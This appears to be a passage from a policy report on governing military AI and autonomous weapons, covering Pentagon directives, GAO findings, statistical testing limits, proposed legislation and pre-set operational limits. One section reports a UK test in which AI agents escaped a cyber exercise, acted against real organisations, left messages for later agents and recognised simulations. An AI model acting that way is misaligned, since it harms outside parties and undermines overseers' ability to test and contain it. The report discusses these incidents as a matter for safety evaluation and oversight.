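NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon the same 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would protect service members and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. The deadline also drew press coverage, including NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

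The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have finished one without announcing it. The January 2023 text is the latest publicly known version.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The orders in NSPM-11 followed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Hegseth issued in January 2026. The strategy, whose title uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense, calls for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing. Its central claim, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend.

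Hegseth gave the reasoning in a speech at SpaceX that month, quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He said that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that a department whose staffing and committee cycles take months or years can't win it. According to GAO, the strategy sets new timelines for development and directs officials to measure what new AI does for the mission. It also redefines responsible AI to include using models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

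There is a serious argument for fielding defences sooner. A defence that arrives a year late protects nobody during that year, and reviewers can easily count the harm a bad weapon might cause but overlook the harm from having no weapon. If a rival's missiles can already get through existing defences, fielding an imperfect replacement may well save lives.

The strategy treats checks mainly as a source of delay, which is nearly the opposite of what the department used to believe. The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI said that testing and assurance would speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. Both views could be right about different systems. A committee that meets every three months to discuss a document probably just slows things down, but a test that finds a fault before fielding may save the year it would take to regain the crews' confidence.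 The strategy's general claim does not help officials tell useful checks from those that only cause delay.

It also confuses buying a system quickly with letting it act quickly. These are separate decisions, and the case for the first does little to support the second. The Pentagon could field a targeting tool within months and still have crews use it slowly while they learn where it goes wrong.

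### How closely projects follow the guidance

GAO's October report gives rare evidence of what happens in practice. GAO surveyed 10 officials involved in building 10 weapons and tools that use AI for purposes such as recognising targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions. It asked them about six "tenets" of responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo, on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

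Four of the officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, NPR reported. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using it in an operational environment.

The last figure is the least worrying, since a team that finds no risks probably hasn't looked very hard. The answers on monitoring are more troubling, because a fault that nobody could foresee will first appear in use, if at all, and a project with no monitoring plan will find it late.

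Ten projects out of 378 can't support an estimate for the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage, when questions about monitoring may still be open. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and nobody had broken a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo, which is weaker than a department instruction. The findings therefore provide little evidence about compliance with Directive 3000.09, which is binding, and more about how well officials follow voluntary guidance when the leadership is pressing for speed.

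A staff shortage also limits the help projects get in applying the tenets. The division that provides this help had authority to hire 10 people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts, and GAO found that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. With 378 uses of AI, that is one person for every 126. Officials told GAO that better access to expertise in applying the tenets would help them.

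The division is part of the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, which used to report to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department moved that office under the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job includes developing new weapons. The move could bring safety advice closer to the engineers who need it, but it also puts the advisers under an official with a strong interest in getting things built.

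GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum where officials are supposed to resolve problems with responsible AI. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the report came out.

### Britain, Australia and the intelligence services

Britain's Ministry of Defence similarly calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets in its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. People can supervise the system in real time or set its parameters beforehand. The ministry opposes weapons that would operate without such involvement throughout their life cycle. It doesn't insist on approval for each shot because, for example, a Royal Navy ship under attack by hypersonic missiles may have to open fire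 faster than a person could react.

Australia's 2019 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons describes the country's approach as a "system of control", in which law, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures each constrain the weapon at a different stage. This approach does not rely on any single decision, and it suits machine speed because most of the constraints apply before the weapon is switched on. But the people responsible for each constraint may assume that another one will catch the problem.

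An automatic missile defence on a ship could satisfy all three countries' standards. The standards would differ more on a tool like Maven. The British policy covers AI across defence, including software that isn't part of a weapon. A 2024 ministry directive, JSP 936, turns that policy into duties for project teams and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. An allied headquarters could therefore have British officers working under a formal AI policy that covers their targeting software, alongside American officers whose main autonomy directive does not cover it.

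Intelligence services publish much less. In 2020 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued ethical principles for AI that call for human judgement, especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties. That is a sensible priority for an agency that mostly collects and analyses information, but it gives little guidance on an AI agent that disrupts a foreign network in milliseconds. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published a paper on the ethics of AI in 2021. It also sets out principles and has no equivalent of the Pentagon's two senior reviews.

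General AI laws and policies mostly don't cover national security agencies. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Australia's 2024 policy on AI in government excludes the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community. Legislators had reasons for these exemptions, since a public register of AI systems would conflict with a spy agency's need for secrecy. But as a result, the agencies with the fastest and most secret systems rely heavily on rules they write themselves.

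### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

A directive is also easy to change, because the department that has to follow it can rewrite it. Congress could put the main requirements into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it passes almost every year. Both chambers considered doing so in their bills for fiscal 2027. Basumallik and colleagues compared the drafts in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December.

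| Version | Stage | Provisions on autonomy and AI |
|---|---|---|
| House | Committee draft; the House passed its bill on 22 July | The Pentagon must update its autonomous weapons policy within a year of enactment, with procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force |
| Senate | Committee reported its bill on 16 June | Sets out a detailed policy for autonomous weapons using the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard, but does not directly address the waiver |
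| Negotiated | Text released on 8 December | Includes sections on autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, data security for AI systems, and a plan for drone-centred units |

The entries for the negotiated version come from the procurement and research titles of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). They show that Congress is still legislating on particular autonomous systems. They do not show whether either chamber's general policy on autonomous weapons survived the negotiations, or whether the drafts' provisions on AI incident reporting and on using AI agents at scale did. Those provisions could appear in later titles. In the 2026 act, Congress put the rule on waiver notices in section 1061 and the AI oversight provisions in the 1500s, long after the research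 title.

The text was also not yet law on 8 December. Both chambers released versions that day, and the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) suggests they still had differences to resolve.

The House draft leaves the content of the rules largely to the Pentagon and mainly requires it to be able to name the people responsible. The Senate draft would stop a future secretary from quietly lowering the standard, but Congress would have to amend the law whenever the technology made a detail obsolete. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a prescriptive law could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review it. That seems a reasonable compromise for rules about software, though it would also give opponents a regular chance to let the rules lapse. Without such a law, the Pentagon can rewrite the directive on its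 own, as long as it briefs the defence committees within 30 days.

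## Testing systems whose behaviour cannot be fully foreseen

Officials who approve a fast system before it is fielded depend heavily on its test results. Successful tests can put an upper limit on how often the system fails, but only under conditions like those tested, and no number of them can prove that it cannot fail.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. For more than about 30 trials it is close to

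p = 3 / n

a shortcut called the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be 1 per cent, or 10 failures in 1,000 actions. A cyber agent that takes 100 actions a second could have the same clean record and fail once a second.

Ruling out lower failure rates takes far more trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 10 live trials a day | Time at one simulated trial a second |
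|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 days | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 820 years | 35 days |

To rule out the error rate of one in 10,000 in the Patriot example, the Army would have needed 30,000 trials without an error, about the number of sorties flown in the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. Simulation makes that many trials feasible, but its results apply to the real world only to the extent that the simulator resembles it.

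A system that fails 1 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If 20 suppliers each submit such a system, one of them will pass on average. A supplier who can keep retaking the test will eventually pass without improving the system, so officials need to see every attempt.

Requiring zero failures can also reject good systems. A system that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI, addresses this by limiting both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. To keep each risk at about 5 per cent in this example, testers would need more than 3,000 trials and would pass a system with up to about 22 failures.

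Officials have to decide what failure rate is acceptable, because statistics can't settle it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI, treats this as a value judgement, like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Once officials have chosen a rate, anyone can calculate how many trials it requires and check whether the testers ran that many. Testing an aircraft against aviation's limit would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years, so engineers also have to analyse individual parts and build in backups. That is harder with a large neural network, which doesn't divide neatly into parts with their own failure rates.

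### When the result stops applying

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the system will meet in use. If the software that mistook radiators for people passes 300 trials in buildings without radiators, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 per cent for its failure rate in similar buildings. But if the army then moves to a town where one building in 20 has a row of radiators behind a window, and the software mistakes half of those rows for people, its failure rate there is at least 2.5 per cent.

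A software update has a similar effect, because the 300 trials tested the old version. Retraining a model to recognise one new vehicle can change how it classifies others, so testers who fix a fault halfway through a test should also restart the count.

An enemy can make a system fail more often than its test results suggest, even when the software and location stay the same. A classifier may misread only one image in 10,000 on average, but an enemy who discovers which paint pattern causes the error can paint that pattern on every truck.

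Trials can also be less independent than they look. Three hundred passes over the same four trucks on one dry afternoon are closer to four trials than to 300. For high-risk uses, *Bounding the Black Box* would require testers to cover the whole range of expected conditions or record what they left out. If that record showed that nobody had tried the system in snow, a commander would know that its test results are no reason to trust it there.

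### Operational and adversarial testing

Engineers usually start by checking a weapon against its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops then use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. This reveals problems that engineers would miss in a clean hangar, such as dust on a lens, a weak radio link or a crew that skips a step when it's tired. Live trials are expensive, so testers run few of them, but they can repeat the same scenarios in a simulator. If the results agree, testers have some reason to trust the simulator on thousands of further cases, though it will still leave out anything its designers didn't think of.

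In adversarial testing, a "red team" plays the enemy. It may jam the system's radio and satellite navigation, feed it false signals (known as spoofing), or disguise one kind of object as another. The team looks for the worst cases instead of sampling typical ones, so its results don't give a failure rate. If it breaks the system in an afternoon, an enemy probably can too, but two weeks without finding a failure shows only that this team couldn't break the system in that time with the tools it had.

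### Testing the operator and the system together

Testing the software and the operator separately is a poor way to predict how they will perform together. If the software is wrong once in 100 cases, an alert operator who catches nine errors in ten reduces the error rate to one in 1,000, while a bored operator who catches only one in ten reduces it to nine in 1,000. A joint rehearsal might have revealed that the Patriot crew's tactical director misunderstood what "ready" would do.

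These tests are hard to make realistic because errors are rare. If one case in 1,000 contains an error and each case takes 86 seconds, an operator would have to work non-stop for about 30 days to meet 30 errors. Testers can plant errors more often, but an operator who keeps finding them will stay more alert than in real service, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high. By the rule of three, even an operator who catches all 30 could still be missing one error in ten. Long shifts with few planted errors, pooled across many crews, would measure the catch rate more accurately but would take up a lot of the crews' time.

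### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that are party to the protocol to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The parties include Britain, Australia and China but not the United States, where the Pentagon's own rules, including Directive 3000.09, require legal reviews.

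Lawyers reviewing a weapon check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. A soldier with a rifle distinguishes fighters from civilians, but an autonomous weapon does part of this itself, so the lawyers need to know its failure rate, how testers measured it, and which conditions they left out. The law of war sets no maximum failure rate, so the lawyers have to judge whether the rate is acceptable. They may clear a weapon for use against warships on the open sea but not for use in a town.

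Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review any new "means or method of warfare", a phrase broad enough that lawyers could apply it to targeting software such as Maven, which Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover. But the article doesn't create an inspector, require states to publish their reviews, or define when an updated weapon counts as new. Reviewers could fill that last gap by requiring another review whenever a retest shows a material change in what the weapon attacks or how often it errs.

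### Retesting and monitoring in service

The easiest way to retest an update is to rerun the old test cases. That catches faults the engineers have reintroduced, but it proves little if they tuned the new version on those cases. Testers therefore need to keep some cases secret and keep adding new ones. Incident reports from the field are a good source of new cases.

Monitoring continues the test after fielding, under real conditions and with far more trials than any test range could provide. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions a day and analysts check a random 5 per cent of them. If its failure rate jumps from 0.1 to 1 per cent after an update, the system will fail about 20 times every two days, and the analysts can expect to see about one of those failures. They would detect the change sooner if they checked more actions or concentrated their checks on the first days after an update.

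This works only if the analysts can find out what happened. A missile that hits the wrong house may look like a success on the operator's screen, because it hit the house the software chose. In a war, the evidence may arrive weeks later or never, so a low count of known failures can mean that nobody checked.

### Certification and the Pentagon's test office

A bill in Congress would write several of these practices into law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, in June 2026. It would bar the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has certified it. The director's office oversees the armed forces' operational tests.

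The director would have to certify that the weapon allows for "ultimate human responsibility", and that testers had shown that it meets the department's standards for security, safety and reliability. An independent red team would have to attack it under jamming, spoofing and disrupted communications. Testers would have to test it again after "any significant software update or change in operational environment". The director would also have 18 months to publish test standards, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together.

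The retesting duty addresses two of the main reasons a test result stops being valid, though the bill doesn't define "significant" or set a maximum failure rate. Certification wouldn't apply to supervised weapons, such as a ship's missile defences, or to decision-support systems. It probably wouldn't apply to cyber agents either, since the bill defines the use of force as kinetic.

Large parts of S. 4682 went into the Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That draft would make the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". But the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) proposes cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, from $336.1 million in fiscal 2026 to $112.4 million in fiscal 2027.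 Total spending on research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion, so the office's share would fall from about $1.60 in every $1,000 to 33 cents.

Hegseth had already ordered the office in May 2025 to cut its staff by more than half, arguing that it did redundant work and slowed the fielding of good weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* reports that the order left 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended contractor support. The office had regained some posts by January 2026, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems,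 watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth of oversight".

The office exists to check the armed services' evidence, because a service that has spent years on a weapon has a strong interest in a good result. Hegseth may be right that some of the office's work duplicated other work. The services will still run their own tests, and an outside overseer does add meetings. But if the office takes on the duties in S. 4682 with a third of its former budget, systems will probably either wait a long time for certification or be certified after only superficial checks.

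### The assessment framework in section 1533

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a framework for assessing AI models. The framework could apply to some of the software that certification under S. 4682 would miss. It must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and ethical principles, with the level of assessment depending on the risk of the particular use.

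The team was due to be in place by 1 June 2026. It must finish the framework by 1 June 2027, and the department must assess the systems that meet the 500-user threshold by 1 January 2028, except any still solely in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues object that Congress set no minimum performance standard and that the timetable is too slow for the technology. A model that changes monthly would go through about 24 versions between the act's passage and the assessment deadline.

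### The British test of July 2026

A test meant to measure risky behaviour safely can also produce that behaviour in the real world. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave AI agents a cyber security exercise on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to find out how much the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Staff noticed unusual traffic and shut everything down within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

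The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. It has since begun adding such monitoring and tighter network controls. A military test range for cyber agents would need the same precautions, because an agent there might have more powerful tools and be able to reach a foreign network.

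Nine of the ten runs involved one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Five of the seven models showed no such behaviour, but they had only 44 runs between them. Even if those five counted as a single system, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at nearly 7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The runs weren't fully independent either, since one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

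The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that most of the models tested often carried on with actions that the same models described as harmful when asked directly. Questioning a model about the rules is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. The researchers also warn that a model's behaviour in a simulation is a less certain guide to its behaviour in service when it recognises the simulation. They excluded one newer model, GPT-6 Astra, from part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. A simple missile seeker cannot do this, but for agents built on language models, a million simulated trials may provide much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

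### Models that change every month

The strongest practical objection to this testing is that it takes too long. At 100 trials a day, a test of 3,000 trials takes a month. If the developer releases a new model every month, it will always have replaced the tested version by the time the results are ready. An agency that insists on testing each model first may end up defending its networks with an old model against attackers who use the latest one.

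However, an agency doesn't have to install every release. It can keep a tested version in service until a newer one passes, and NSPM-11 already directs agencies to ensure that suppliers can't materially change a system without approval. Being three months behind hardly matters for a tool that summarises reports, but it might for a cyber agent, so the agency should spend its limited testing capacity on cyber agents first. Engineers can also keep the software that nominates targets separate from the software that answers questions in English, so that an update to one doesn't require a full retest of the other.

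Better methods can shorten the tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, instead of only recording whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, which lets the researchers forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the scale of the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes a related approach, simulating a model's actual use before its release. Neither approach removes the problem of changed conditions, because a forecast based on this month's queries may be wrong if an enemy starts sending different ones.

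Some of the delay comes from a shortage of people and test sites, which Congress can reduce. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a central register of test facilities and regional test hubs so that the armed forces could test weapons more efficiently. The House of Representatives' text of the defence bill negotiated in December has a section on them and another on an alternative test pathway for some programmes. More sites would help, but someone independent would still have to judge the results.

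An agency that can't wait for a long test can limit the system to a small number of actions per mission and raise the limit as its record grows. If the failure rate is at most 1 per cent, a system limited to 50 actions per mission would average at most one failure every two missions, while one limited to 5,000 could average up to 50 failures per mission. The lower limit also gives operators a chance to examine the first failure before many more occur.

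## Setting limits before a system acts

A commander who cannot approve each action of a fast system can still decide beforehand what the system may do. The commander then exercises judgement in one authorisation instead of hundreds of separate approvals. There is time to spend a day on that authorisation, ask a lawyer to read it, or refuse to sign it. However, the commander has to judge situations that have not happened yet.

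### Five kinds of limit

A useful authorisation fixes the permitted actions, the targets, the area, the duration and the number of actions. The examples below are invented.

| Limit | Radar-hunting drone | Cyber defence agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Fire a missile at a radar | Disconnect a computer, or block traffic from an address |
| Targets | Two named models of air-defence radar | Office computers, but no servers or medical equipment |
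| Area | A square 10 km on each side | One base's network |
| Duration | 14:00 to 16:00 today | Seven days |
| Number of actions | Two | Ten an hour |

The system must have no power to widen these limits. If the drone finds a radar just outside the square, it must leave the radar alone or ask permission, however valuable the target looks.

Limits help even when testers have misjudged the software. Suppose a drone searches A square kilometres for T hours, r objects resembling a radar appear in each square kilometre every hour, and the software mistakes a fraction f of them for the real thing. Until the drone runs out of missiles, the expected number of wrong attacks is

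A × T × r × f

If r is 0.05 and f is 1 per cent (both invented figures), a drone that roams over 500 square kilometres for eight hours will make two wrong attacks on average, while one confined to the area and hours in the table will make 0.1. The reduction is twentyfold whatever the value of f. If the software is ten times worse than its tests suggested, the confined drone's average rises to one, but it cannot make more than two wrong attacks because it is allowed to fire only twice.

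Some limits are more dependable than others. A clock and a counter are so simple that engineers can build them separately from the AI, as part of an automatic stop. An area limit is nearly as simple, though an enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals can give a drone a false position. The target limit is the weakest because it relies on the same classifier whose mistakes worry the commander. An order to attack only radars won't protect a van with a dish on its roof if the software classifies the van as a radar.

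A numerical limit also suits decision-support systems, which do not fire weapons themselves. If a headquarters can properly review 42 targets an hour, its commander could cap the software at 42 nominations an hour to prevent a backlog that could lead reviewers to hurry.

### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the most detailed American proposal for such limits in June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, rank or engage targets. Designers would have to build in constraints on each weapon's actions, targets, area, time and context, and the weapon could not expand them "without explicit human authorization". The bill doesn't mention a limit on the number of actions, though a commander could add one under "other relevant constraints".

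Under the HALO Act, a weapon would have to complete its engagements within a set time and area and against a set group of targets. If it couldn't, it would have to stop until an operator and a commander had worked out what went wrong and recommended changes. Directive 3000.09 already has a similar rule, but it lets the weapon continue once an operator has given further input. The HALO Act's rule is more careful but much slower, and a drone with ten minutes of fuel left would probably crash before the evaluation was finished.

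The bill also requires fresh approval. The designated commander, a senior officer whom the bill makes accountable for the weapon, would have to review the case before the weapon attacked targets nobody had authorised or materially expanded its targets or area. Congress would need to define "materially". If an order names two radar models and the enemy fields an upgraded version of one, two reasonable officers could disagree about whether the weapon may attack it.

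The strictest clause covers lost communications. If an uncrewed platform loses its link, its weapon may not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 applied this rule to semi-autonomous weapons. The HALO Act would extend it to autonomous weapons, in effect making them semi-autonomous whenever they lose their link.

That protects civilians when nobody can recall the weapon. But armed forces want autonomous drones largely because enemies jam radios, so the drones would lose their main advantage just when their operators needed it. An enemy could also protect its radars by jamming the drones sent to find them. This would give the armed forces a strong incentive to have operators select targets very broadly before launch, although under the bill a general class, such as one model of tank, does not count as a specific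 group.

The bill has wide exemptions. Its design rules would not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons, or systems that only identify potential targets. They would probably not apply to Maven. Defences against incoming missiles and shells would also be exempt when there is no time to authorise each engagement, provided that death or serious injury is not foreseeable. The same list includes "unmanned aircraft systems" without qualification. Schiff presumably meant defences against drones, but the literal wording exempts the drones themselves, which would defeat much of the bill's purpose.

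The bill is tougher on defensive weapons than current policy in one respect. It would end the exemption from senior review for supervised base and ship defences that cover a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would have to certify that such a weapon can distinguish military targets from civilian ones in cluttered surroundings.

The HALO Act remains a proposal. The Arms Control Association reported in July that the Senate Armed Services Committee based its draft mostly on a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

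### Judging every possible strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, reaches similar limits by a legal argument. A person who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, but the law still requires a person to judge whether each attack is lawful. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period of its use, and allow for foreseeable changes. Nobody can do that for a weapon that roams over a province for a week, so the commander has to reduce the possible outcomes to a number that one person can think through.

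The drone in the table, for example, has a two-hour window that ends at 16:00. If a school beside one of the radars lets its pupils out at 15:00, a strike that would be lawful at 14:30 may be unlawful half an hour later. The commander could end the mission at 14:45 or exclude the school's surroundings from the area. A staff officer can work out these limits with a map and a timetable, without needing to understand the drone's neural network.

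The ICRC proposes limits on an autonomous weapon's types of target, on the duration, scale and area of its operation, and on the situations in which it is used. It also wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it in time. It distinguishes targets that are military by nature, such as warships, from those that are military only because of how they are used. A house with a sniper in it may be a lawful target, but it stops being one when the sniper leaves, and a drone that recognises the house by its shape cannot detect that the sniper has left.

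The ICRC goes well beyond the HALO Act in two ways. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and it would confine the rest to places without civilians or civilian objects. Militaries already follow much of this in practice. The ICRC reports that they mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. But the limit on where the weapons may be used would be hard to accept as a general rule. Read literally, it would forbid an automatic gun that protects a power station from drones, because the power station is a civilian object.

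These limits are not yet law. At a United Nations conference in November 2026, Russia and the United States blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

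### A commander's intent or enforceable rules

Armies have long dealt with subordinates who are out of contact. Under "mission command", NATO's general philosophy of command, a commander states a mission's purpose, intended result and limits, and leaves the method to the subordinate. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to extend this approach to machines. In *Meaningful Human Command*, they argue that direct human control wastes a machine's speed and depends on a constant radio link, which an enemy can attack.

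In one fictional example, a robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly concealed one. The commander puts concealment ahead of speed and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down, which adds 2 or 3 per cent to the journey, and only reports the delay. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

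Hepworth and colleagues regard this as good judgement, since the commander's main purpose was to save the soldier. Under the HALO Act, a weapon would have had to stop. The vehicle is unarmed, so the bill wouldn't cover it, and the difference in stakes probably justifies different rules. A detour mostly endangers a patient who is also in danger if the vehicle waits. A weapon that exceeds its limits because it has inferred what its commander really wanted may kill someone the commander never considered.

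Before the vehicle left, the commander could also have allowed a detour of up to 10 per cent if it lost contact. Hepworth and colleagues mention an earlier proposal for similar control directives, modelled on the instructions patients write about their future medical care. A written exception gives the machine the same freedom without letting it decide when a limit no longer applies, but the commander has to anticipate the fallen tree, or at least delays in general.

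*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make the limits much harder to exceed. A planner writes a mission plan in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with rules that a computer can apply. An officer approves the plan, and the approval records that officer as the person who set its scope. Before the system carries out any act, a separate component checks the act against the rules and allows it, refuses it or passes it to a person. The paper compares the officer to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. Everyone attributes the resulting trades to the investor.

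One military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. A dedicated chip runs some of its rules and blocks any manoeuvre outside the plan, even when the drone has no radio link. While the drone is out of contact, its authority expires when it reaches the limits set in the plan. A plan could require both a commander and a legal officer to approve selected kinds of engagement.

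Such a system can enforce only the limits somebody wrote down. Blycha and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a machine given an incomplete objective may push whatever was left out to an extreme. A drone with limits on area, time and targets could obey all of them and still choose an angle of attack that drops debris on a village. Standards such as proportionality, which weighs civilian harm against military advantage, can't be reduced to a simple rule. The proposal would use other software to check compliance with some standards written in ordinary language, but that software could also make mistakes. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, so the case for the design still rests mostly on argument.

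For the use of force, it seems sensible to set the outer limits in rules the system cannot override and to let it interpret the commander's intent only within them. Australia's defence policy allows this because, as Blycha and colleagues describe, it lets a named Accountable Officer choose the form of human control for each AI function.

### When review is worth the delay

An authorisation must also state which actions the system may take without a person's approval. An opinion article in the national security outlet The Cipher Brief proposes sorting actions by whether they can be reversed, whether their effects stay contained, and how widespread those effects would be. Patching an isolated computer would be a candidate for automatic action, but a lethal strike would not.

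A simple calculation makes this more precise. Let p be the share of the system's proposed actions that are wrong, and q the share that are wrong and still go ahead after a person has reviewed them. H is the average harm from a wrong action, and D is the average cost of waiting for the review. Acting at once costs p × H on average, and reviewing first costs q × H + D. Acting without review is therefore worthwhile when

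(p − q) × H < D

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs. Reversibility matters because it lowers H. If a mistake does h units of harm an hour, takes u hours to undo and leaves lasting damage L, then

H = h × u + L

An agency can reduce u by keeping a technician on call, but the technician can't reduce L. For example, reconnecting a hospital's computers may take a few minutes, but it can't reverse the death of a patient who died while the computers were off.

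This example uses invented numbers for three things a military cyber agent might do when it detects an intruder. One unit of harm is losing one office computer for a day, and a review takes ten minutes.

| Action | p | q | H | (p − q) × H | D | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one office computer | 5% | 1% | 1 | 0.04 | 10 | Act at once |
| Cut off a military hospital's network | 5% | 1% | 10,000 | 400 | 200 | Review first |
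| Disrupt a server in another country | 20% | 5% | 100,000 | 15,000 | 500 | Review first |

For the office computer, D is based on a one in five chance that the intruder reaches 50 more machines during the review. For the foreign server, p is higher because attackers often work through innocent people's computers, and H is much higher because another state may retaliate.

The margin for error in the estimates matters as much as the answers. H would have to be 250 times higher for review to become worthwhile for the office computer, and 30 times lower for review to stop being worthwhile for the foreign server, so the agency can settle both cases in advance with rough estimates. The hospital is a close call, because halving H would make the two choices equal, and a fast-spreading attack that tripled D to 600 would reverse the answer.

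In a close case, the agency should look for an action that does less harm if it's wrong. It could block traffic between the hospital and the rest of the network for ten minutes, leave the computers inside the hospital connected to one another, and call a person. The block expires unless someone confirms it. The hospital gets most of the protection at once, and a person still makes the decision that could hurt patients.

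### The case for letting machines act first

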